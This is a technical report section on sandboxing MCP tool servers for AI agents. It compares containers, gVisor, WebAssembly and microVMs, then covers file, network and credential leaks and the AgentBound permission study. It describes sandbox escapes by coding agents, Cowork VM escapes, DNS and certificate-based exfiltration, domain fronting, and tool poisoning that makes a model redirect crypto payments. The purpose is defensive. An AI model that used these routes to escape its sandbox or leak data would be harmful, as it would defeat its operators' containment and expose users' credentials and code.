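gVisor still relies on the host's kernel for memory and processor time. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) measured one effect of this by running a program that used a lot of memory next to as many as seven others. The program slowed down as neighbours joined, both in ordinary containers and in gVisor, because all of them were waiting for the same locks in the host's kernel. In Firecracker, it was slow just after startup, while the host was supplying memory, and the neighbours had no effect after that. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface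 Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) likewise rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because gVisor depends on the host's operating system.

### WebAssembly components and Wassette

WebAssembly is a program format that first ran in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can do calculations, use its own block of memory and call functions the runtime provides, but it has no instruction for making a system call. A component is a WebAssembly program with a precise description of the functions it needs and offers. WASI is the standard set of functions for things like files and network connections. According to WASI's documentation, a WebAssembly program starts with no access and gets only what the host grants.

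If the example server were a component, the runtime would give it a handle to the project folder. To open the test log, the server would pass that handle and the path `test.log` to WASI's file-opening function. The runtime would check that the path stays inside the folder and then make the real system call. The server has no handle that leads to the SSH keys, so it can't request access to them.

This control is precise, but it is only one layer. An attacker can escape through a flaw in the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code or in a function the runtime provides to modules. The attacker is then in an ordinary process with the runtime's rights. On a laptop those are usually the developer's, so it makes sense to put the runtime in a container as well.

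In August 2025, Microsoft released Wassette, which applies this to MCP. The host application starts Wassette like any local tool server. Wassette then downloads components from a registry, runs them in the Wasmtime runtime and presents their functions to the model as MCP tools. In a demonstration in Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025), the user asks GitHub Copilot to summarise a web page, and Copilot requests permission for the component to contact that page's domain. If the example server ran this way, the developer would grant it access to one folder and one domain.

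Because the model requests these permissions, prompt injection can mislead it into requesting too much. The user's approval is then the only safeguard, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the user checks the request. A permission file written in advance and reviewed once is probably safer than a series of dialogs during a task.

Developers have to rewrite an existing server before it can run on Wassette. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that they must target wasip2, the second version of WASI, and write functions instead of servers. Microsoft provides examples in Python, JavaScript, Rust and Go, so a server's dependencies matter more than its programming language. wasip2 has no function for starting another program, so a component can't run Git, a compiler or a shell. That probably rules out many of the servers in which Li and colleagues found system functions.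 Libraries that contain machine code for a particular processor won't run either, unless someone compiles them for WebAssembly.

The example server would be one of the easier cases because it only reads files and sends web requests. However, the Wassette README reproduced in MCP Directory's *wassette* warns that the software is in early development and not ready for production.

### Speed, memory and compatibility

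Quoted startup times for these runtimes differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because they measure different things. Firecracker's best-known figures, a boot in 125 milliseconds and less than 5 megabytes of overhead, date from 2020 and describe a bare virtual machine. The gVisor measurements of 2019 are also outdated because gVisor has changed how it intercepts system calls.

Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, timed container startup from launching the virtual machine to running the program. They used one physical machine with 8 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, with the images already downloaded. Docker took 572 milliseconds, gVisor 684, Kata 1,913 and Firecracker 2,422.

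Both authors work for Edera, which sells a competing product, and they averaged only five runs. Docker also started faster on top of Edera's hypervisor (381 milliseconds) than on plain Linux, which is odd because the hypervisor adds a layer. The gap of about 110 milliseconds between Docker and gVisor is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the extra second or more that Kata and Firecracker took is too large to be noise.

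Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025) measured much lower startup times for Firecracker in *WebAssembly and Unikernels*. They started each function 1,000 times on a machine with an AMD Ryzen 7 5700U laptop processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. They built the Firecracker functions as unikernels, each a single program combined with only the operating system parts it needs. A tool server written for Node.js would normally boot a full Linux kernel instead.

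| Average startup time | WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | Firecracker from scratch | Firecracker, machine prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that returns its input | 5.6 ms | 94.1 ms | 30.1 ms |
| Mandelbrot calculation | 16.9 ms | 94.2 ms | 30.3 ms |
| Image processing | 188.0 ms | 96.3 ms | 31.1 ms |

WebAssembly lost its lead on the third function because Wasmtime compiled the program at every start, and this program included a large image library. Wasmtime can store the compiled code and skip that step on later starts. Compiling in advance also makes functions run faster once they have started. *Lumos* (2025) found that precompiled WebAssembly functions took at most 1.1 times as long as functions in running containers, while interpreted ones took up to 55 times as long.

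System calls are slower in gVisor than in microVMs. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Kata and Firecracker created new processes faster than Docker because the guest kernel can handle such calls itself. gVisor was the slowest, and a simple web server took about 15 times as long to answer a batch of requests in gVisor as in Docker. But compiling the Linux kernel took at least 50% longer in Kata than in Docker, probably because a kernel build opens thousands of files and Kata has to pass file requests between guest and host.

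None of this matters much for the example server, which reads a few files and then waits for the issue tracker. It would matter for a server that runs builds or searches a large repository. *Sandlock* (2026) warns that build tools can also depend on details of system calls that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

A microVM's main overhead is memory, since each one has its own kernel and file cache. Huang and colleagues report that a DeepSeek machine can hold at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Nearly 160 machines have about 250 terabytes of memory in total, which works out to roughly 0.5 gigabytes per container and 2 gigabytes per microVM, including the workload inside. The containers and microVMs run different kinds of tasks, so the difference isn't due to the boundary alone.

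Some of the memory is wasted because the host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file data, and because a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has stopped using. Huang and colleagues cut peak memory use by 40% by letting the guests share the host's copy. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, changed the guest kernel so that it reports to the host which memory belongs to a waiting agent and which to a finished tool. On six tasks with each of three coding agents, this reduced memory use by 34 to 45%, but the agents took 1 to 5% longer.

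| | Startup | Memory per instance | System calls and files | Compatibility | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | 572 ms | About 0.5 GB at DeepSeek, including the work | Direct to the host's kernel | Nearly all Linux server software | Any |
| gVisor | 684 ms | The program plus a Sentry and a Gofer | Slowest system calls; web server about 15 times slower than in Docker | Fewer programs than Docker, because some system calls are missing | Any |
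| Kata Containers | 1,913 ms | The program plus a guest kernel and its file cache | Fast system calls; slow for work with many files | Most container images | Virtualization support in the processor |
| Firecracker | 2,422 ms for a full container, 94 ms for a small unikernel | About 2 GB at DeepSeek, including the work | Fast system calls; no live shared folder in DeepSeek's setup | Most Linux software | Virtualization support in the processor |
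| WebAssembly | 6 to 188 ms when compiling at startup | The program's own memory, inside the runtime's process | No system calls; the runtime checks each file request | Only programs built for it | Any |

The unikernel startup figure and the WebAssembly figures come from Fiasco and colleagues. The other startup figures in the first four rows come from Moore and Zenla.

Most recent laptops have the required processor support. Rented cloud servers are often virtual machines themselves, and a microVM can run inside one only if the provider allows nested virtualization. The alternative is to rent a whole physical machine, which Moore and Zenla priced at more than $4 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual server.

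### Systems that give each session its own machine

Many products for running AI agents now include a virtual machine, so developers don't have to set one up. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, lists 22 sandboxes for agents, including his own, and 12 of them run every workload on a separate kernel. The sandboxes built into the large AI companies' own coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, mostly rely on operating system features instead.

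Docker Sandboxes starts a microVM for each coding agent. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the microVM has its own kernel and Docker Engine, so an agent can build and run containers without access to the host's Docker socket. The agent can become root inside the microVM because Docker relies on the hypervisor as the boundary, not on user accounts in the guest. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, which uses the virtualization built into macOS, Windows or Linux. Docker points out that Firecracker's boot time and overhead figures therefore don't apply to Docker Sandboxes.

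Many of the tool servers run outside this virtual machine. The agent connects to a gateway on the host, and the gateway starts any registered local stdio servers there. If the developer registers the example server with its usual npx command, the agent is confined but the server still has all the developer's rights. A server packaged as an image runs in a container under the host's Docker. Docker's architecture page says the gateway can also check calls against a policy, but this has the same weakness as the approval dialog, because it covers only the messages. To confine the server in the virtual machine, the developer would have to install it there and have the agent start it directly.

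A sandbox also persists until the developer deletes it. Installed packages and files remain when the agent stops, so anything an attacker has planted in the machine is still there at the next start.

Kubernetes Agent Sandbox offers something similar for company clusters. It adds a new kind of object, a Sandbox, for a single long-running container that keeps its state and identity (Kubernetes, 2026). Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes it as an orchestrator that leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata, which an administrator selects through the RuntimeClass setting. If nobody has selected one, a Sandbox is normally an ordinary container. Kata Containers confirms that its integration with Agent Sandbox works but describes the documentation as limited.

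Starting a machine in advance hides most of the startup time. Agent Sandbox can keep a pool of environments ready and assign one when a session begins. Google Cloud says its managed version, *Agent Sandbox*, provides an environment in less than one second this way. The idle machines take up memory, so the operator has to pay for more hardware.

Wu and colleagues name Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and E2B as cloud platforms that give each agent its own microVM. This separates customers from one another but not the tools of a single agent, because the same machine holds the agent's software, its working files and the tool processes it starts. If the example server and a malicious server ran there under the same account, the malicious one could read the issue tracker token. A separate virtual machine for each server would prevent that, but ten servers would then need memory for ten kernels.

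DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that ran an ordinary `grep` over the entire file system, which read a special kernel file and crashed the kernel. Such a crash stops every container on that kernel, but the virtual machine protects the physical host.

### Ways past a virtual machine

Moore and Zenla examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024 and concluded that a separate kernel for each container protects the host from all of them. This is good evidence against relying on containers alone, but it can't show that virtual machines are safe, because the study selected flaws in Linux and container software and excluded those specific to other kinds of isolation, such as hypervisor escapes.

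The best-known example of such an escape is VENOM, a 2015 flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk drive that could let a guest run code on the host even if nobody used the drive. Firecracker avoids this risk because it has no floppy drive, and it has hardly any other devices. Having fewer devices leaves less code to attack, but each remaining device still processes data that a hostile guest controls.

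KVM is part of the host's Linux kernel, so Firecracker and Kata on Linux still depend on that kernel being secure. Moore and Zenla cite earlier attacks on Firecracker and Kata that used operations the host performs for the guest. An administrator who moves a server from a container to a microVM therefore still has to update the host's kernel as well as the guest's.

Information can also leak between sandboxes without an escape. Reading a file takes less time if it is already in the host's page cache. Abudraham and colleagues found that one sandbox could use this timing difference to tell which files another had recently read. This worked in Docker, gVisor and virtual machines, as long as both sandboxes read the same underlying file through the host's cache. On a WordPress site, they could distinguish some user and administrator actions, though they did not build a complete attack. The signal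 weakened greatly or disappeared when the virtual machines bypassed the host's cache or had their own storage devices.

The leak reveals which files someone used, not what the files contain, so it mainly matters for servers that several customers share. Preventing it conflicts with saving memory, because DeepSeek's 40% reduction comes from letting guests share the host's copy of common files, and the timing method depends on the same kind of sharing.

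A virtual machine protects the host from the guest, but it can't protect the guest from the host, which starts the machine, sets its network rules and chooses its shared folders. Malicious software on the host can change all of these. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin bypassed the isolation and network limits inside Cowork's virtual machine on Windows. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host. Later in July 2026, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had enabled the Cowork agent to escape its virtual machine and reach the host Mac.

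## Files, network and credentials: what still passes through the boundary

Even in a microVM, a hijacked example server could post the project's source code to the issue tracker. The server has to read the project folder, connect to the tracker and use the token, so the developer must open the boundary in three places. An attacker who controls the server can use all three without escaping the microVM. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that isolation without control of outbound traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". The post is on the blog of Vercel, a hosting company that sells such sandboxes, but the point applies to any sandbox.

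### Shared folders

The start command mounts the example server's project folder read-only, which still exposes any passwords saved there, often in a file called `.env`.

Oliveira and Fiser (2025), in *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, tested a containerized server for Playwright, a tool that controls web browsers. They requested `/etc/passwd`, the list of a Linux machine's accounts, and the server returned the container's own copy because a container has a separate file tree. Outside a container, the server would have returned the host's file. They advise developers never to mount the home directory, the Docker socket, cloud login profiles or the SSH agent, a program that uses the developer's keys on behalf of other programs.

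Many servers check each path themselves to stay inside one folder, and this check is easy to get wrong. If a server only checks that a path begins with `/home/dev/project`, then `/home/dev/project/../.ssh/id_rsa` passes, because `..` means the parent folder. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, can pass a stricter check because the link is inside the folder even when its target is outside. The server has to work out the real location first, then make sure that nobody swaps the file before the server opens it. In a container, neither trick reaches the SSH keys, so a mistake in the check exposes much less.

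Symbolic links in a writable mount are also a risk to the host. The server can create a link in the project folder that points to the developer's SSH key. The link is broken inside the container, but a program on the host that follows it, such as a script that packs the project for upload, will read the real key.

Read-only settings can fail too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a medium-severity flaw in Docker Sandboxes that affected read-only folders added to a running sandbox. The software applied the restriction to the folder's location inside the virtual machine, but not to the underlying virtio-fs share. Code in the sandbox could work out a second path to the folder and write to it that way. A test write to the folder's usual path would not have revealed the flaw, because it would have failed as expected.

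### Files that trusted programs run later

A writable project folder is dangerous because developers' tools run some of the files in it. A code editor may read a settings file that lists commands to run when the project opens. A Python extension may start the interpreter it finds in the project, and Git runs helper programs named in the repository's configuration. These tools usually run on the host with all the developer's permissions. If a confined server can write such a file, an attacker who controls the server can get a trusted program to run commands outside the runtime without having to escape it.

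In July 2026 the company Pillar Security published seven findings about the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe what went wrong. In four of the seven cases, the agent wrote a file that it had permission to write, and a program on the host later treated the file as trusted configuration and ran something because of it. The other three had different causes:

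- Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything except a list of dangerous operations, and the list was incomplete.
- Codex ran a Git command without approval because its name sounded harmless, although its arguments could change what it did.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach the Docker socket, and Docker did work for them that their own sandboxes prohibited.

The makers of Cursor and Codex fixed the flaws in their products. Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity findings and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google considered them difficult to exploit, since the developer must first trust a project that contains hidden instructions for the agent. Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines, so it has an interest in the subject, but the other vendors'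 fixes confirm that the problem is real. Google's argument is weaker for tool servers, because a malicious server with a writable mount can write the file itself, without any prompt injection.

The example server never needs to write to the project, so the read-only mount prevents this attack. A server that edits code is safer with a private copy. Docker Sandboxes shares the working folder with write access by default, but Docker's *Security model* describes a clone mode where the agent can only read the original repository and edits a clone. When the developer fetches those changes, Git leaves out the clone's hooks and local configuration but includes any editor settings and build scripts the agent committed, so the developer should read those settings and scripts before opening or building the project.

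Write access outside the project is worse still. NVIDIA points out that an attacker who can change `.gitconfig` in the home folder can redirect sensitive data to their own server.

### Three ways to filter outbound connections

The `tracker-only` network in the start command depends on a filter for outbound connections. The filter should run outside the sandbox, where a hijacked server can't turn it off.

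| What the filter checks | Good for | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| The destination's IP address | Any protocol, private networks, machines with fixed addresses | Connections to other sites at the same address |
| The host name | Web services whose addresses change | Some connections to other sites behind the same provider, and any data sent to the permitted host |
| The full request, after decryption | Services of which the server needs only a few functions | Data inside permitted requests |

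Filtering by IP address works poorly for most web services. A content delivery network, which serves websites from machines around the world, may use one address for thousands of unrelated sites. A rule that admits the issue tracker could then also admit a site the attacker hosts on the same network. Addresses also change. If the developer allows the tracker's current address, the server will stop working when the tracker moves, and someone else may get the old address. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* recommends address rules for private networks and unencrypted traffic. It warns that code can connect directly to any address in a permitted range, regardless of the host name rules.

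Filters can check the host name of an encrypted web connection without decrypting anything, because the program's first message contains the name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Vercel's firewall compares this name with its list and passes permitted connections through still encrypted.

However, the encrypted request contains its own host name, which can differ from the readable one. Suppose one provider hosts both the tracker and an attacker's site. A program could name the tracker in the readable field and the attacker's site in the encrypted request, and some providers would deliver the request to the attacker. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* lists this technique, known as domain fronting, among the attacks that its sandbox doesn't stop. Many providers reject mismatched requests, but the developer can't control whether a provider does.

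A permitted domain name can also lead to an unexpected address, because whoever controls the domain can change its DNS record to point to a machine on the developer's own network. A filter that checks only the name would allow the connection. Vercel's firewall therefore checks the address too, and its blocked address ranges override permitted names. Wildcards such as `*.example.com` are also risky, because some services give each customer a subdomain and an attacker can sign up for one.

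On a cloud machine, the filter should also block the metadata service. This service, at a fixed local address (usually 169.254.169.254), gives programs information about the machine and often temporary credentials for the cloud account. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, by zabuqasem, summarises research by the security group Unit 42 on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The metadata service in AgentCore's virtual machines did not require a session token, so an attacker could have obtained the account's credentials through an agent with a common flaw that lets outsiders choose which address it fetches. A laptop has no metadata service, so moving the example server from a laptop to the cloud would introduce this risk.

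To check the full request, a proxy has to decrypt it. The proxy presents the tool server with its own certificate for the tracker's name, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real tracker. The tool server accepts that certificate only if the developer has configured it to trust the proxy's certificates. The proxy can then permit the one type of request that creates a ticket and refuse all others.

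In Vercel's system, a request that matches no rule goes to the permitted domain unchanged, so a rule for certain paths doesn't block the others. To block them, the developer has to add a final rule that rejects everything.

### Data that leaves through permitted services

A program normally looks up a host name before it connects, and an attacker can use that lookup to send data out by putting a piece of it in the name. The DNS query then reaches whoever runs the name server for that domain. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records that Docker Sandboxes applied its outbound allowlist to web traffic but forwarded DNS queries for any name. Unit 42 found a similar gap in an AgentCore mode that Amazon advertised as having no external network access.

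NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted DNS resolvers. This helps only if the resolver refuses to look up unknown names, since an ordinary resolver will forward the attacker's query. The example server doesn't need DNS, because a proxy outside the container can look up the tracker's name.

A filter also can't stop the server from sending data to an allowed service, as Anthropic warns in its guide to deploying agents securely. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes this problem with the GitHub MCP server. Users gave the server access to all their repositories, so malicious or compromised tools could read private ones and publish the contents in public ones. All of that traffic goes to GitHub, which any developer using the server has to allow.

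A permitted server can forward data to an attacker without its operator knowing. In October 2026 the security startup AIR disclosed such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak* that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate. The certificate caused that server to send a request containing the data to a server the attacker controlled. The sandbox's firewall did not block this because the sandbox itself contacted only the approved server.

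AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had told his team that it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. A proxy that decrypts requests would probably have prevented the attack, because it opens its own connection to the approved server and does not need to pass on a certificate from the sandbox.

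### What a thief gets from each kind of credential

A container can't limit what someone can do with a stolen token at the service that accepts it. Oliveira and Fiser make this point about tokens with too many permissions, and it applies to virtual machines too.

The example's start command puts the token in an environment variable, which is the simplest method, but every program in the sandbox can normally read the variable. Tuttle notes that malicious code can copy such a credential elsewhere and use it long after the sandbox has stopped. The thief can also delete projects if the token allows it. Docker passes on only the variables that the developer names, but some sandboxes inherit the developer's whole environment. For those, Apache Magpie uses a small script that removes cloud keys, GitHub tokens and similar variables before the agent starts.

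Oliveira and Fiser recommend a separate token for each server, limited to the exact actions it needs and valid for minutes. The example server's token would only allow it to create tickets in one project. A thief can still copy the token but has little time to use it. The short lifetime helps much less if the server can renew the token by itself, because an attacker who controls the server can then renew it too. The Model Context Protocol leaves these choices to developers, and the NSA notes that the protocol's core specification doesn't require tokens to expire.

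A server's read-only mode cannot replace a read-only token. Oliveira and Fiser found such modes in 6,032 of the 22,000 server repositories they analysed, but not all of them worked. Some relied entirely on the model to follow the restriction, and others had filters that an attacker could bypass by writing the command differently.

A credential broker keeps the token out of the sandbox. In Docker Sandboxes, the broker is a proxy on the host, and the sandbox contains only a placeholder. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy determines whether a request matches a declared service, which header to write and which value to put there. If the example server worked this way, it would send its ticket with the placeholder, and the broker would replace the placeholder with the real token before forwarding the request.

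| How the server gets the credential | What a thief can copy | What the thief can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token in an environment variable | The token | Everything the token permits, from any computer | Until someone revokes it |
| Short-lived token limited to one action | The token | Create tickets in one project, from any computer | Minutes, or longer if the server can renew it |
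| Broker outside the sandbox | A placeholder | Send requests that the broker approves, through the hijacked server | As long as the thief controls the server |

The protection in the last row depends on the broker's rules. If the broker adds the token to every request to the tracker, the attacker has all of the token's permissions for as long as the hijack lasts. If it adds the token only to requests that create tickets, the attacker can only create tickets.

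Credential brokers have their own drawbacks. A broker has to decrypt the tool server's traffic to a service, so it can read everything the server sends there. It also holds the real tokens and has to send each one to the right service. Brokers don't work with every protocol, either. Vercel's, for example, can't add credentials to Postgres connections.

Docker Sandboxes failed at this last task until version 0.55.0, released on November 30, 2026. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes the flaw, which involved kits. These are packaged agent configurations that developers often download from others. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that when a developer approved a kit's request for a key, Docker recorded the permitted domains but never used the record. The proxy sent the real key to any domain named in the kit's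 current version, so a malicious update could redirect it to an attacker. The log showed an allowed connection without mentioning the key. No one has reported an attack that used the flaw. A stolen key would keep all its permissions, so it makes sense to use a token with few permissions even with a broker.

A credential can also end up in a sandbox by accident. Daytona (2026), which rents out sandboxes for agents, disclosed in April that attackers could have stolen its users' login credentials from inside a sandbox. They would have had all the permissions of the account that started the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes, and their actions would have looked like ordinary activity in the audit log. Daytona's proxy now removes the credential from requests before they reach the sandbox.

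### One hosting credential for more than 3,000 servers

With shared hosting, a tool server's security also depends on the host's credentials, which its users never see. Smithery is a registry of tool servers that also hosts many of them. It builds developers' source code into images and runs them. In October 2025 the security company GitGuardian described a flaw in the build step. Each submission named the folder that the build should use, but Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the submitted code, so a submission could read the build machine's home folder.

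That folder contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran its servers. Smithery's build machine used the token to store images, but the token also gave control over the running servers, because Fly.io uses one type of credential for both tasks and separates the two only by permissions. GitGuardian found 3,243 apps in the account, most of them hosted MCP servers, and the token's holder could run any command on them. The researchers recorded the traffic arriving at one server and found an API key for the Brave search service in a client's request.

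Fly.io runs apps in virtual machines, so the servers already had the strong boundary that protects one customer from another. That boundary didn't help here because the token gave access to every machine. If the example server had been among them, an attacker could have taken the tracker token, even if the developer's client supplied it with each request, which Trend Micro considers the safest arrangement. A token that expired within minutes would have limited the damage, but GitGuardian notes that most MCP servers use long-lived keys.

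GitGuardian reported the flaw on June 13, 2025. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed the fix on June 15. According to SC Media, there is no indication that attackers exploited it.

### A minimum policy for the example server

The following policy gives the example server what its two tools need. The layout is only illustrative, since each product has its own format.

```
files
  read       /home/dev/project, except .env and key files
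  write      /tmp only, held in memory
  never      home folder, Docker socket, SSH agent, cloud profiles

network
  incoming   none (the server uses stdio)
  outgoing   POST https://tracker.example/api/projects/42/tickets
  DNS        none (the proxy looks up the tracker)

credentials
  container  a placeholder
  broker     a token that can only create tickets in project 42,
             replaced every 15 minutes
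```

Most of the start command stays the same. The `--user` option is worth keeping even for well-known servers. Of the repositories Oliveira and Fiser analysed, 5,414 included a Dockerfile, but only 1,276 of those set a low-privilege user. The developer can hide `.env` by mounting an empty file over it, though moving it out of the project is safer. If anyone ever committed the file, the server can still read old copies in the Git history, so the developer should replace the passwords they contain.

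The `tracker-only` network should connect the container to the proxy and nothing else. The proxy is both the filter and the broker, and `TRACKER_TOKEN` now contains the placeholder. The developer must also give the server the proxy's address and make it trust the proxy's certificates. If the server doesn't use the proxy, its connection fails and no data leaves.

Anthropic describes a stricter arrangement for its own agent. The container starts with `--network none`, so direct connections and DNS lookups fail. The developer mounts the proxy's Unix socket, a file through which two programs on the same machine can exchange data. Unlike the Docker socket, it connects only to a program that filters web requests. Software that expects a normal network address needs a small relay inside the container.

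Some trackers don't offer tokens this narrow. For those, only the proxy's rule on outgoing requests limits the server to creating tickets, and a mistake in the proxy would expose the whole account.

An attacker who takes over the server under this policy can read the project's files and create tickets in project 42. If outsiders can read those tickets, the attacker can use them to leak the source code. The developer can prevent most of this leakage by making project 42 private in the tracker. A size limit on requests would also help, because the attacker would need many tickets to copy a large codebase, and somebody would probably notice them.

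## What isolation stopped in tests, and what it could not stop

Every tool server needs a policy like the one above, but few users will write one by hand. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts a policy from a server's source code, asks the user to approve the details and enforces the policy with a Docker container. They then ran malicious and vulnerable servers inside it.

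### From a permission manifest to a container

AgentBound starts from a permission manifest, a JSON file that comes with the server and declares which kinds of access it needs. The idea comes from Android, where an app must declare its permissions before it can use them. To build the vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues took 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched each to Android permissions. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone and added some that desktop programs need. The published list has 18 capabilities:

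| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading the clipboard, writing to the clipboard |

A manifest names kinds of access, not particular folders or websites. The user approves those when the server starts. For the example server, the three steps would look like this:

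| The manifest declares | The user approves | The container gets |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` | `/home/dev/project`, read-only | A read-only mount |
| `mcp.ac.system.env.read` | `TRACKER_TOKEN` | That variable and no others |
| `mcp.ac.network.client` | `tracker.example` | A firewall rule for that host |

If the host application requests a permission outside the manifest, such as write access for this server, AgentBound stops the launch. If a server always contacts the same website, its developer can put the address in the manifest, but if a folder changes between runs, users have to approve it each time. The server's code doesn't change.

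The manifest is the weak point because a malicious server's author writes it too. The author can declare file access, which looks normal because most servers need it, and request the whole home folder at startup. The server then gets whatever access the user approves.

A manifest also covers a whole server, although the server's tools may need different access. In the example server, only `read_file` needs the project folder. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) checks individual tools. It infers from a tool's description which files the tool should return, then replays malicious and harmless calls to see whether the tool returns any others.

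### What 296 popular servers need

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from the directory PulseMCP and could use 296 of them. For each server, one language model drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and a second model merged them into one. The researchers did this twice for every server, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, at a total cost of $99.25.

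| Capability | Share of the 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network connections | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

About half of these servers could therefore run with read-only mounts and a temporary directory.

These figures are much higher than the 56% for network functions and 24% for file functions that Li and colleagues reported. Much of the gap probably comes from their narrower scan and from differences in the samples. Every server in the AgentBound study had at least 59 stars, and popular servers handle files more often.

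Li and colleagues found system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 48% of servers, but Bühler and colleagues report that only a small minority need to run commands or create processes. Li and colleagues may have used a broader category, or the language models may have missed some of these uses.

### How accurate the generated manifests are

AgentBound's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 developer verdicts. Bühler and colleagues posted manifests to 96 projects as GitHub issues and asked the developers to review them. Developers accepted 17 and rejected 4, while 71 (74%) got no answer and 4 were still under discussion. With so few verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%, and developers who answer such requests may not be typical. One developer objected that permission to read environment variables should name the exact variables.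 Another pointed out that their server only called web services and didn't need to read files.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries, which the paper gives as 96.5% in one place and 96.4% in another. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a generator that left every manifest blank would have scored around 80%. Each server had 17 yes-or-no entries, and a typical server needs only three or four capabilities.

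Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 matched the handwritten version exactly. The other 20 had 29 differences in total: 23 missing capabilities and 6 unnecessary ones. The paper also reports that the generator found 96% of the capabilities in the handwritten manifests (a recall of 0.96). That is hard to reconcile with 23 omissions, because the handwritten manifests would have to average more than 11 capabilities per server.

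Omitting a needed capability from the manifest is safer than including an unnecessary one. When the sandbox blocks something the server needs, the server fails and somebody corrects the manifest. An unnecessary capability causes no visible problem, so it is likely to stay.

### The attack tests

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals SSH keys and ran it under three settings. Without a sandbox, it read the private key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could still read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key.

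They then tested four servers from a public dataset and the ten servers in harishsg993010's *Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)*, a set of deliberately insecure servers for security training.

| Server | Attack | Did AgentBound stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Sends requests to an attacker's address | Yes |
| Weather | Sends requests to an attacker's address | Yes |
| Time | Tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments | No |
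| WeChat | SQL injection | No |
| Challenge 1 | Basic prompt injection | No |
| Challenge 2 | Tool poisoning | Yes |
| Challenge 3 | Excessive permission scope | Yes |
| Challenge 4 | Rug pull: a tool's description turns malicious after the user has come to trust it | Yes |
| Challenge 5 | Tool shadowing | Yes |
| Challenge 6 | Indirect prompt injection | No |
| Challenge 7 | Token theft | No |
| Challenge 8 | Malicious code execution | Yes |
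| Challenge 9 | Remote access control | Yes |
| Challenge 10 | Several attacks combined | In part |

The paper reports nine blocked attacks, which matches this table if the last server counts as blocked. All nine needed a file, a program or a network address outside the server's permissions. The Google Maps server, for example, assembles the attacker's address from a list of character codes, so someone reading the source code may overlook it. The sandbox still blocks the connection, because the firewall only permits connections to Google's own address for the service.

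With the poisoned tool descriptions, the model still reads the hidden instructions and may follow them, but AgentBound prevents the server from opening the confidential file or contacting the attacker's site.

Stricter isolation of the servers would not stop the redirected payment, because no server accesses anything forbidden. The time server only supplies a description containing an instruction to send every cryptocurrency transfer to a certain address. When the user later makes a payment through a separate wallet server, the model fills in that address as the recipient, and the wallet server sends the request to its usual service. Only the recipient is wrong, so a defence would have to compare it with the one the user named.

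In an SQL injection, the attacker hides database commands in text that the server copies into a query. The WeChat server can't work without its database, so the sandbox has to let the query through.

These results show that the enforcement works once somebody has granted the right permissions, but not how often ordinary users would grant them. A tester approved the permissions, and the researchers wrote the manifests for the ten challenge servers by hand during the tests, when they could look up what each attack did. Fourteen servers are also too few to give a meaningful success rate.

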